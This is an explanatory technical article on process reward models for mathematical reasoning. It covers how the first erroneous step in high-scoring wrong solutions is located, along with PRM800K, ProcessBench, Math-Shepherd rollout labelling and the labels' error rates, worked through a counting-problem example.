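# Locating the first erroneous step in high-scoring wrong reasoning chains

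## The first error in a wrong solution that scores well

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution for correctness, given the problem and the earlier steps. Researchers have developed PRMs mostly for mathematics, where a language model writes out its reasoning as a chain of steps and one error can invalidate all the steps after it. An outcome reward model is simpler. It scores the whole solution at once and learns only from whether final answers match the reference. A PRM normally needs more detailed training data, in which people or an automated method have marked the wrong steps.

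Solutions that score well but end in a wrong answer are useful for training because each contains a mistake that the current PRM misses. They are easy to find because a program can check the final answer, but locating the mistake is harder. To do this, developers have used human experts, language models acting as judges, and sampling procedures that test how often a language model can still reach the right answer from a given step. Others insert the error themselves so that they already know where it is.

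A small counting problem shows what such a solution looks like. The task is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6, and a language model answers in eight steps:

1. Add the two counts and subtract the overlap.
2. There are 25 multiples of 4.
3. There are 16 multiples of 6.
4. The sum is 41, which counts the overlap twice.
5. Numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are divisible by 24.
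6. There are four of these.
7. 41 − 4 = 37.
8. The answer is 37.

Step 5 is false because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The overlap is the eight multiples of 12, so the answer is 33. The error is easy to miss because multiplying the two divisors does give the right rule whenever they have no common factor.

### From step scores to a choice between solutions

Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it by multiplying the step scores. Others use the lowest step score, as the evaluation in *SCAN* (2025) does, or the score of the last step.

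The rules can rank solutions differently. In an invented example, a PRM gives 0.98 to every step of the counting solution except step 5, which gets 0.85. The product is then 0.74, the minimum 0.85 and the last score 0.98. A correct solution to the same problem takes twelve steps and gets 0.97 for each, so its product is 0.69 and its minimum and last score are both 0.97. Only the minimum ranks the correct solution higher. The product ranks it lower only because it is longer, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this slight bias against longer solutions.

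In practice, the choice has mattered less than this example might suggest. Lightman and colleagues selected among 1,860 solutions per problem and solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared more rules in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using 23 mathematical benchmarks and eight solutions per problem. The last step gave 72.7% accuracy, the minimum 72.2% and the product 72.0%, differences that were not statistically significant. The maximum did clearly worse, at 68.8%, as expected of a rule that ignores every weak step.

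Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the right rule for combining step scores depends on how the PRM was trained. If its scores estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, successive scores overlap in what they measure, so multiplying them makes little sense and using the last score works better. If they estimate whether each step is correct, the product or the minimum is appropriate. Under either of those two rules, the lowest step score limits the solution's score. The counting solution's score therefore depends mainly on the score the PRM gives step 5. If that were 0.10 instead of 0.85, the product would fall to 0.09.

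### Why selection favours overrated solutions

Best-of-N means sampling N solutions and returning the one the PRM scores highest. It is both a way of using a PRM and a common way of evaluating one. In experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, at least one of the eight sampled solutions reached the right answer on 79.8% of problems, while the solution the PRM scored highest did so on 72.7%. On roughly one problem in fourteen, the PRM scored a wrong solution highest when a right answer was available.

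Drawing more samples does not necessarily help. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a simplified reward model that either accepts or rejects a whole solution. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and α the share of wrong solutions that the model accepts. If the model accepts every correct solution, then as N grows the chance of returning a correct one approaches

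p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With enough samples, there will always be some accepted solutions. The model's verdict doesn't distinguish among them, so the formula gives the fraction that are correct. If one solution in five is correct and the model accepts every correct solution and 20% of the wrong ones, the ceiling is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.16), or 56%, regardless of the number of samples. Cutting α to 5% raises the ceiling to 83%. A model that rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one has no such ceiling and only requires more samples.

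That asymmetry is clearest when only one kind of mistake occurs. If the model in the first calculation, which already accepts some wrong solutions, also rejects half of the correct ones, the accepted pool gets worse and the ceiling drops from 56% to 38%. There is still good reason to worry most about accepting wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong open PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors.

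Real PRMs give graded scores, and choosing the highest score creates a separate problem. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, treat each score as a true value plus a bounded bias and random noise. The highest-scoring candidate then tends to be one whose noise raised its score. For example, a good candidate might have a true value two noise standard deviations above that of every bad rival. With no bias, it would lose about 8% of the time against one rival and about 41% of the time against fifteen, even though the PRM is equally accurate in both cases.

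Search applies this selection repeatedly. It scores each prefix (the problem together with the first t steps of a solution), keeps the best and extends them. In Joo and Klabjan's analysis, a greedy search that keeps only one prefix cannot recover once it picks one from which no continuation reaches the right answer. A 5% risk at each of eight steps adds up to a 34% risk overall. Beam search, which keeps several prefixes, fails only when all the prefixes it keeps are bad, so it reduces the risk without removing it. Cinquin and colleagues found that tree search guided by a PRM did no better than best-of-N despite generating considerably more text. Search relies on scores from earlier in a solution, which were less closely related to final correctness. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

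The theory does not predict that more samples always do harm. Lightman and colleagues found that their PRM's lead over majority voting widened as N increased. On the easiest problems, their outcome reward model got slightly worse with more samples, apparently because the larger pool contained wrong solutions that it scored too highly, while the PRM's performance held steady on the same pool. How soon overrated solutions dominate the selection depends on how many there are and how much the PRM overrates them.

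### Hard negatives and the first error

A hard negative is a solution with a wrong answer that the current PRM nevertheless scores highly. Mining means sampling many solutions and keeping the hard negatives. The practice goes back to Lightman and colleagues, who sent "convincing wrong-answer" solutions to human labellers. Hard negatives are useful because the PRM must be wrong about at least one step in each, unless the automatic checker misgraded the answer. Agrawal and colleagues instead apply the term to single steps, including true ones that appear too early in a solution.

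The first error is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, put this formally by attaching labels to prefixes and not to isolated steps. Write y(t) = 1 if the prefix ending at step t contains an error and y(t) = 0 if it does not. Adding further steps cannot take the error out again, so

y(t + 1) ≥ y(t).

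The labels for the counting solution are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The first error is at the fifth label, where the sequence changes from 0 to 1, and its position determines all the other labels.

The later steps are much harder to judge one by one. Step 6 correctly counts four multiples of 24 up to 100 (24, 48, 72 and 96), and the arithmetic in step 7 is correct. Yet both steps rest on a false premise and lead to a wrong answer, so two careful labellers could reasonably disagree about whether to call them right. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this ambiguity as the reason for asking only about the earliest error. Zhang and colleagues drop all steps after the first wrong one from their training data, to avoid confusing the model. Lightman and colleagues had another reason to stop at the first mistake: they wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision, and stopping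 there meant that their labels revealed only the mistake's location.

Under this convention, the counting solution yields four steps marked right, one marked wrong and three unused. Everything a PRM can learn about mistakes from this solution therefore depends on the single "wrong" label.

### What the final answer leaves open

Comparing 37 with 33 shows that the counting solution contains an error, but not which of the eight steps introduced it. Jia and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem because the available label applies to the whole solution, while training needs one for every prefix. A labelling method that guesses the wrong step produces training data like the following.

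| Step | Error marked at step 5 (correct) | Error marked at step 7 (too late) | Error marked at step 3 (too early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add counts, subtract overlap | right | right | right |
| 2. 25 multiples of 4 | right | right | right |
| 3. 16 multiples of 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 4. Sum is 41 | right | right | unused |
| 5. Divisible by 24 | wrong | right | unused |
| 6. Four of these | unused | right | unused |
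| 7. 41 − 4 = 37 | unused | wrong | unused |
| 8. Answer is 37 | unused | unused | unused |

Marking the first error too late, at step 7, labels the wrong steps 5 and 6 as correct (false positives). The PRM already scored step 5 too high, and training on this example pushes that score higher. The "wrong" label at step 7 is accurate for the prefix, which contains an error, but step 7 itself is a correct subtraction, so the PRM may learn to give low scores based on the wrong feature of the text.

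Marking the error too early labels a correct step as wrong, which is a false negative. The PRM then learns to give a low score to a true statement about multiples of 6, and the false claim about 24 never enters the training set because labelling stopped before reaching it. Neither an early nor a late mark corrects the mistaken high score that made the solution worth mining. A late mark is probably worse for best-of-N, since it makes the PRM more likely to accept this kind of wrong solution.

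### ProcessBench

Comparing methods for finding the first error requires solutions whose errors experts have already located. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, a dataset of 3,400 such solutions, for this purpose. A model receives a problem and a solution split into steps and must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Numbering starts at zero, so the correct answer for the counting solution would be 4.

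The problems come from four existing test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH reach competition or Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and passed an examination for the task, but they hesitated when unsure how to approach a problem, so the organisers gave them reference solutions.

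Three experts labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, the organisers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the organisers discarded the solution. In all, they discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation.

| Subset | Flawed / flawless solutions | First three experts agreed, flawed | First three experts agreed, flawless | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
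|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 / 193 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 594 / 406 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 / 339 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 / 241 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Experts usually agree that a sound solution is sound, but they agree much less often about flawed ones. On the flawed solutions in the hardest subset, the first three experts agreed less than half the time. Even these figures overstate agreement because they exclude discarded solutions. With those included, the first three experts agreed on slightly under half of all the solutions they saw. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, particularly on Olympiad problems, and that the discards may have removed especially difficult cases.

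ProcessBench scores a model with two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and b the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

One early PRM had a = 18.0% and b = 82.0% on the MATH subset, so its F1 was 2 × 18.0 × 82.0 / 100 = 29.5. The ordinary average is 50. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model that passes every solution, with a = 0% and b = 100%, gets an F1 of zero. A near miss earns no credit, so naming step 6 of the counting solution counts the same as finding no error.

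The flawed solutions in ProcessBench are generally not hard negatives. Of the 2,221, 521 reach the right answer, so mining for wrong answers would never collect them. Zheng and colleagues also did not select solutions for high PRM scores. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model finds errors in fairly typical solutions. A PRM with a respectable F1 can still miss the errors in its own hard negatives, because these are by construction the errors it tends to miss.

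### Boundary cases

The definition of a first error works well for the counting solution but less well for some others, such as those that correct their own mistakes. Suppose step 3 had claimed 17 multiples of 6, the next step had corrected this to 16, and the solution had then made the false claim about 24. Taken literally, the first error is the count of 17. A labeller who stops there records a harmless mistake and misses the one that produced the wrong answer. The rule that a wrong prefix stays wrong also fails, because the correction repairs the prefix. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and treat it separately.

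A step can also be true but unjustified, as it would be if a solution opened with "the overlap contains eight numbers" and gave no reason. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error when it affects the validity of the solution, which leaves the annotator to decide how much a reader may reasonably fill in. Lightman and colleagues instead told their labellers to accept a correct step only if its computations were easy to verify. A step marked as the first error in one dataset can therefore be acceptable in another.

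The position of an error also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Most pipelines split a solution at blank lines, which language models use inconsistently. If steps 4 to 6 of the counting solution formed one paragraph, a single "wrong" label would cover a correct sum, a false claim about divisibility and a correct count of multiples of 24. The first error would also move from step 5 to step 4, even though the reasoning was the same. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks before annotation, so that each step held one logically complete piece of reasoning. The model also altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

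## PRM800K and human labels on convincing wrong answers

PRM800K is a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Lightman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, released it in 2023 alongside *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had already asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, with reference solutions provided. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about eighty times as many labels on harder problems, and they used a PRM to choose which solutions people labelled.

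### How the PRM chose solutions

The problems came from MATH, and the solutions came from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to write one step per line. In the first of two collection phases, which supplied only about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution. The alternatives were often repetitive, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions.

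Phase 2 replaced this with ten rounds of mining. In each round, Lightman and colleagues:

1. sampled N solutions to each problem;
2. compared the final answers with the reference answers automatically;
3. ranked the wrong-answer solutions by the score of their current best PRM;
4. sent the top K to the labellers;
5. retrained the PRM on all the labels so far before starting the next round.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tried selecting the K highest-scoring wrong solutions for each problem and the K highest-scoring across the whole pool. A quota for each problem keeps the problems varied, but it sends the top-ranked wrong solution to a labeller even if the PRM already rejects every wrong solution to that problem. This may explain one solution from the ninth round, which the PRM had scored at about 0.01. PRM800K is therefore not made up entirely of hard negatives.

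Automatic grading can also let correct solutions into the pool of high-scoring wrong ones. The grader was deliberately conservative and sometimes rejected a right answer written in an unusual form. The PRM is likely to score a correct solution highly even if the grader rejects it. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the grader wrongly rejects 1% of them, while the PRM overrates 5% of the 500 wrong ones. The pool then contains 25 real hard negatives and up to five correct solutions, so correct solutions can make up a sixth of it. A human reader can catch these cases by finding no mistake, but a procedure that assumes every mined solution contains an error would have to mark a correct step as wrong.

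Mining lowered the share of correct solutions from about 85% in phase 1 to 13% in phase 2, but the share of correct steps rose from 59% to 74%. A convincing wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake, and phase 1 had included many rejected alternative steps.

### What the labellers marked

Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step had to be correct, fit what came before, be something a sensible person might try, and be checkable in about 30 seconds. A step in an approach that eventually failed could still be positive if the failure was not obvious at the time. The neutral label covered steps that were true but redundant or stalling, and some that were technically valid but misleading. A step was negative if it contained a false statement, gave an explanation too thin to check without pencil and paper, or moved into an obvious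 dead end.

In phase 2, labellers stopped at the first negative step, though they could also rate alternatives to it. For example, the solution that scored 0.01 was a 16-step attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller rated the first two steps neutral because they only restated the task and named a method. Step 3 gave 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000, so the labeller marked it negative. The labeller then rated four alternatives to step 3, one negative and three neutral, and left the remaining 13 steps unlabelled. The task took a little over four and a half minutes and produced seven labels, none of them positive.

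Lightman and colleagues collected about 1.09 million labels on roughly 101,600 solutions. After they removed quality-control items and solutions that labellers had not finished, about 800,000 labels remained on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Since 14.2% of those solutions were correct, at most about 64,000 can have a labelled first error.

To check labellers' work, the researchers used solutions for which they had already decided which steps a labeller could reasonably mark wrong. Every labeller answered 30 screening questions, and those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time left the project. Each later round included more such solutions so that the researchers could notice if a labeller's work deteriorated. Labellers could also flag a step they did not know how to rate, report a broken problem or give up on a solution. These checks assessed the labellers but did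 not provide a second opinion on each ordinary solution, whereas ProcessBench had at least three experts read every solution.

### A large PRM in place of the labeller

Collecting human labels again under different selection rules would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues simulated it. In place of human labellers, they used their large PRM, trained on the human labels, to label solutions for training much smaller PRMs. The small models were pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation than GPT-4.

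They first trained a small PRM, the selector, on one labelled solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. From these, they built training sets of various sizes in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong answers, meaning those the selector scored highest. The other 20% were the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether right or wrong, which kept the data from consisting almost entirely of wrong answers. The large PRM labelled all the selected solutions. For comparison, they trained other small PRMs on solutions drawn uniformly. They tested every PRM by using it to choose among 500 solutions to each test problem.

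"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates from the trend lines that selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient, so labelling 10 selected solutions per problem was roughly as useful as labelling 26 random ones. The largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below its trend. The paper attributes this to taking 200 solutions from a pool of only 1,000, which leaves too little variety for selection to help much.

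Selecting convincing wrong answers saves labels but not computation, because the selector has to score 1,000 solutions before anyone labels one. The saving may be smaller with human labellers, who could need longer to find a subtle mistake than an obvious one, whereas the large PRM takes about the same time for both. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of choosing wrong answers from the effect of choosing high-scoring ones. It had no training set of wrong answers chosen without regard to their scores, so some of the gain may come from training on more wrong answers.

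The simulated labels can also pass on the large PRM's mistakes. If the large PRM labelled as correct the counting solution's claim that numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are divisible by 24, the small PRM would learn the same mistake, which a careful person might catch. The 2.6 figure is good evidence that selection can help when the labeller is considerably stronger than the selector, as it was here. It is weaker evidence that selection helps when a PRM mines solutions and then depends on a labeller no better than itself.

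Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selector during collection, using all the labels gathered so far. The process was unstable, and they could not work out why. The resulting PRMs did no better than those trained on solutions from the original, fixed selector. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but acknowledged they had no concrete evidence.

This preliminary experiment compared repeated mining with mining once, so it does not cast doubt on the 2.6-fold gain over random selection. It also does not show that repeated mining fails in general, because a fault in this one unstable procedure could have hidden a real benefit. Possible causes of the instability include a selector that scores solutions on a different scale after training mostly on wrong answers, and mistakes by the large PRM that accumulate from round to round. The experiment did not test either.

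Let's Verify Step by Step (2023) retrained its PRM between rounds of human labeling and ended with a strong one, but nobody collected a comparable set of human labels with a fixed selector. The study therefore supports selecting convincing wrong answers once and leaves open whether repeating the selection with a retrained PRM helps.

### Errors in the human labels

Some apparent labelling errors in PRM800K come from its definition of a bad step. Labellers give a negative label to a true statement that is hard to check, and to a valid move that does not help solve the problem. If a first error is defined as a step that is false or does not follow, some of these negative labels are wrong, even though the labellers followed the instructions exactly.

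The instructions also affect which step labellers mark negative for an omission. Suppose a solution to x² + x = 0 says that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0, and then answers x = −1. The division is valid under the stated condition, so the labeller marks only the final answer negative, for leaving out x = 0. This choice is defensible, but it puts the label on the last step rather than the point where the reasoning stopped covering every case.

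The neutral class postpones some of these decisions but doesn't eliminate them. In one example from the instructions, the problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Listing the first few powers of 2 is useful, but continuing the list eventually stops making progress. Labellers may stop giving positive ratings anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so two of them can label the same step differently and both be right.

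Anyone training a PRM must then decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive, and counting them as negative changed their best-of-N accuracy by less than a percentage point. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) likewise treats neutral steps as free of errors but not optimal. The choice matters much more for locating mistakes. In the greatest-common-factor solution, counting neutral steps as negative would move the first error from the false equation in step 3 to the harmless restatement in step 1.

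Labellers' ordinary slips are harder to measure. A labeller who misses the first error will either mark a later step or find no error. If a labeller judged each step correctly 97% of the time, independently, they would correctly locate a first error at step 5 only 86% of the time, because they must also judge the four earlier steps correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that harder problems made this worse for their expert annotators. Mining for convincing wrong answers may also add to the difficulty, since a mistake that a PRM scores highly may look plausible to a person too, though Lightman and colleagues did not measure this.

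Other projects give a rough idea of how much people disagree. Uesato and colleagues had two people label 20% of their solutions. They then removed annotators with low agreement and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about 20% of the data even though the problems were at grade-school level. In medicine, *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports that two physicians agreed on 84.7% of step labels across 1,000 reasoning chains. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The chains averaged nearly six steps, so if disagreements were independent, the physicians would have agreed on every step in only about 38% of chains. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult chains, which would raise that figure. But both physicians saw the same proposed labels before giving their own, which may have increased their agreement.

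Nobody appears to have published a systematic relabelling of PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) comes closest, arguing from the 75% screening threshold that up to 25% of the final labels may be wrong. The threshold cannot support that figure, because it was the minimum for staying on the project and most labellers may have done much better. It also applied only to screening questions, so the error rate on other solutions, which could have been harder, could exceed 25%. The true error rate remains unknown. A credible estimate would need several experts to relabel a random sample, with results for the mined solutions reported separately.

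### PRM800K in 2025 and 2026

PRM800K's solutions come from a single 2023 model, but researchers still train on its labels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* takes about 345,000 of its 400,000 training trajectories from the dataset. Pisano and Navigli combine PRM800K with nearly a million steps from planning puzzles, where a program can compute each move's quality exactly, and report better results in mathematics and outside it.

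Agrawal and colleagues instead use the labels to pair a better and a worse next step that follow the same prefix. They train the PRM on about 26,000 of these pairs to rank the better step higher. With added examples made from later steps, this cut the share of wrong steps their PRM accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. They attribute the original PRM's leniency partly to unbalanced training data and cite PRM800K, in which 73.1% of steps are correct. But the original PRM was trained on automatically labelled data, so PRM800K is an example of the imbalance and cannot have caused that model's leniency. When they used added examples but trained the PRM to score each step separately, it still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps, so the training method also mattered a good deal.

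Researchers also judge automatic labels against human ones. Zheng and colleagues found that a PRM trained on PRM800K located errors better than the open PRMs they tested, which were trained on automatic labels. *SCAN* likewise starts from the premise that automatic labels are less useful for training than human labels, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, notes that automatic step labels can still lag behind human ones.

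However, PRM800K is small as a test set for locating errors. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 usable complete solutions in its test data, because the phase 2 solutions end at the first mistake. Disagreements with its labels also need careful interpretation, because they can occur on steps that contain no mathematical mistake. Suppose a step is true but badly explained, and a language model continuing from it usually reaches the right answer. An automatic method based on those continuations would mark the step right, but the PRM800K instructions would make it negative, so the automatic label would count as a false positive when scored against PRM800K.

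## Math-Shepherd and rollouts from every step

PRM800K depended on people reading each solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. It treats a step as right if a language model can continue from it to the correct final answer. The only human input is the reference answer to each problem, so the method can label as many solutions as the computing budget allows.

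### The procedure

The language model that continues a prefix to a final answer is called the completer, and each continuation it produces is a rollout. Labelling one solution takes four operations:

1. Split the solution into steps.
2. For each step, give the completer the prefix ending there and sample K rollouts.
3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the reference answer.
4. Label the step according to how many rollouts match.

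If c of the K rollouts match, the two possible labels are

hard label = right if c ≥ 1, wrong if c = 0

soft label = c / K.

Wang and colleagues label every step separately and give no rule for choosing a first error. *SCAN* defines the first error as the earliest step from which no rollout succeeds. The last step needs no sampling because the solution has already given its answer. If that answer is wrong, the last step counts as wrong, so the rule always finds an error in such a solution.

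The table runs the method on the counting solution with K = 8. The success counts are invented, but they follow a plausible pattern.

| Step | Rollouts reaching 33 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add counts, subtract overlap | 6 | 0.75 | right |
| 2. 25 multiples of 4 | 6 | 0.75 | right |
| 3. 16 multiples of 6 | 7 | 0.88 | right |
| 4. Sum is 41 | 7 | 0.88 | right |
| 5. Divisible by 24 | 2 | 0.25 | right |
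| 6. Four of these | 1 | 0.13 | right |
| 7. 41 − 4 = 37 | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| 8. Answer is 37 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

Two rollouts recover from the false claim in step 5 by listing the common multiples (12, 24, 36 and so on), counting eight of them and subtracting to get 33. One rollout still does this after step 6. By step 7 the solution has subtracted the wrong overlap, and no rollout rechecks it.

The rule therefore puts the first error at step 7, two steps too late. The success count falls from seven to two at step 5, which hints at the error, but the hard label discards this information.

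Hard labels can also contradict one another. Suppose no rollout succeeds from step 3 but two succeed from step 4. Step 4 is a possible continuation of step 3, so the right answer was reachable from step 3, and the zero there came from too few samples. SCAN's rule would still place the first error at step 3. Placing the error just after the last success would avoid this mistake, but it would place more errors later than they occur.

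The method also depends on the reference answer being correct. If someone had recorded the answer to the counting problem as 32, the method would count every correct rollout as a failure and would probably mark step 1 as the first error.

### The check against human labels and the cost

To check their labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones on 86% of steps. The hard labels' agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. The soft labels moved closer to the human labels as rollouts increased.

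A sample of 160 steps gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and GSM8K is the easiest of the usual test sets. The check also used a much larger completer than Llemma-7B, the open model with seven billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, that labelled the main dataset. The 86% is therefore weak evidence about the labels on the harder MATH problems. Even with 86% accuracy per step, if mistakes were independent, the method would correctly locate a first error at step 5 only 47% of the time.

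These labels were still good enough to train a useful PRM. Wang and colleagues used it to reward Mistral-7B, another small open model, during training, and then to choose among that model's solutions. Choosing with the PRM raised accuracy from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH.

The main dataset has about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions. Each step gets eight rollouts, so a ten-step solution needs 80. If the solutions averaged six steps, the whole dataset would need roughly 21 million rollouts. Later datasets are larger. VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which covers problems with images, has 3.17 million labelled steps with 16 rollouts each, or about 51 million rollouts in all.

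Some of those rollouts go to steps that are easy to label. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six rollouts per step and continues up to 32 only while the estimated success rate remains uncertain. It trains on soft labels, which benefit from better estimates. With hard labels, varying the number of rollouts would introduce a new inconsistency, because a wrong step from which one rollout in ten recovers has a 47% chance of being labeled "right" after six rollouts and a 97% chance after 32.

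### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

The effect of K follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one rollout succeeds from a right prefix. The method marks that prefix wrong only if all K rollouts fail. If the rollouts are independent, the false negative rate is

(1 − p)^K.

Now let r be the probability that one rollout recovers from a wrong prefix. The method marks that prefix right if at least one of the K rollouts recovers, so the false positive rate is

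1 − (1 − r)^K.

Increasing K lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. The table shows both rates for a hard problem with p = 0.2 and r = 0.1.

| Rollouts per step (K) | Right prefix marked wrong | Wrong prefix marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 34% |
| 8 | 17% | 57% |
| 16 | 3% | 81% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 99.9% |

This follows from the hard label, which depends only on whether any rollout reaches the correct answer. With enough rollouts, any prefix the completer can recover from will eventually get a "right" label.

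To place a first error at step 5, the method must mark four right prefixes right and then the wrong one wrong. With the same p and r throughout, the chance is

(1 − (1 − p)^K)⁴ × (1 − r)^K.

With K = 8, the mark falls on the first erroneous step 21% of the time, too early 52% of the time, and too late 27%. The best choice, K = 10, is right only 22% of the time.

A wide gap between p and r helps far more. When p = 0.8 and r = 0.02, three rollouts per step wrongly reject fewer than 1% of correct prefixes and wrongly accept 6% of incorrect ones. The method suits problems that the completer usually solves and errors from which it rarely recovers.

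It is reasonable to assume that rollouts sampled separately from one prefix are independent, but not that p is the same for all prefixes. If half the correct prefixes have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0 because the completer cannot finish those problems, the average is still 0.2, but eight rollouts mark 51% of correct prefixes as wrong instead of 17%. Extra rollouts barely help, since the completer fails every time on the half with p = 0.

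The calculation also shows which mistakes a second labelling would reveal. A right prefix with p = 0.2 gets a "wrong" label by chance about one time in six, and eight fresh rollouts will usually correct it, but a wrong prefix with r = 0.5 gets a "right" label 99.6% of the time, so labelling it again will almost always repeat the mistake.

Both rates depend on the completer as well as the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) objects to rollout labels mainly because of this dependence. A completer produces a false positive when it recovers from a wrong step, and a false negative when it makes a mistake after a right one. A stronger completer raises both p and r, so it rejects fewer right steps but also repairs more wrong ones.

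A rollout can also succeed by luck. If a problem has four answer options and the completer guesses at random after a wrong step, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight rollouts reaches the correct answer. VisualPRM400K-v1.1 includes open and multiple-choice versions of the GeoQA+ geometry questions. The average success rate is 57% on the open version and 85% on the multiple-choice one. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, though the questions in the two versions may also differ in difficulty.

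### What the number of successes reveals

A hard label treats one success in eight rollouts the same as eight in eight. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this loses. If a rollout from a given prefix, right or wrong, succeeds with probability q, the number of successes c in K rollouts follows a binomial distribution. The observed share c / K has mean q and variance q(1 − q) / K, so it approaches q as K grows.

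In practice q is unknown and c is known, so Li and colleagues reason backwards. They call a step reliable if q is at least some threshold τ, and they describe how q varies across steps with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. After c successes in K rollouts, the updated distribution of q is again a beta distribution, with parameters a + c and b + K − c. The probability that a step marked right is unreliable is the part of that distribution below τ:

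P(q < τ | c successes) = I_τ(a + c, b + K − c),

where I_τ is the regularised incomplete beta function. Li and colleagues prove that this probability falls with every additional success, whatever the values of a, b and τ. Moving from c to c + 1 multiplies the distribution by a factor proportional to q / (1 − q), which shifts weight towards higher values of q.

Suppose K = 8, τ = 0.25 and every value of q is equally likely beforehand. A step with one success has a 70% chance of being unreliable. The chance is 40% with two successes, 5% with four and about 0.01% with seven. In the counting solution, the "right" label on step 5 is therefore much less certain than the one on step 4.

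"Reliable" here describes only how often the completer succeeds, so a false step can easily pass the test. If step 4 had given the sum as 42, most rollouts might correct the error, so q would be high and the step would count as reliable. A correct step in a very hard problem can have a q close to zero. The analysis therefore identifies labels that depend on a few lucky rollouts, but it cannot detect an error that the completer nearly always corrects.

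Li and colleagues tested the idea on VisualPRM400K-v1.1, in which only 3.6% of steps have a "wrong" label. They trained PRMs on different quarters of the data and measured how well each classified human-labelled steps. A random quarter gave an F1 of 63.4, the quarter with the lowest average success rates gave 64.2, and a quarter favouring solutions with both right and wrong labels gave 64.7. The last two had similar shares of wrong steps, but the mixed solutions had higher success rates. Li and colleagues attribute their advantage to more trustworthy "right" labels, though the half-point gap supports this only modestly. The larger gain over random selection seems to come from including more wrong steps.

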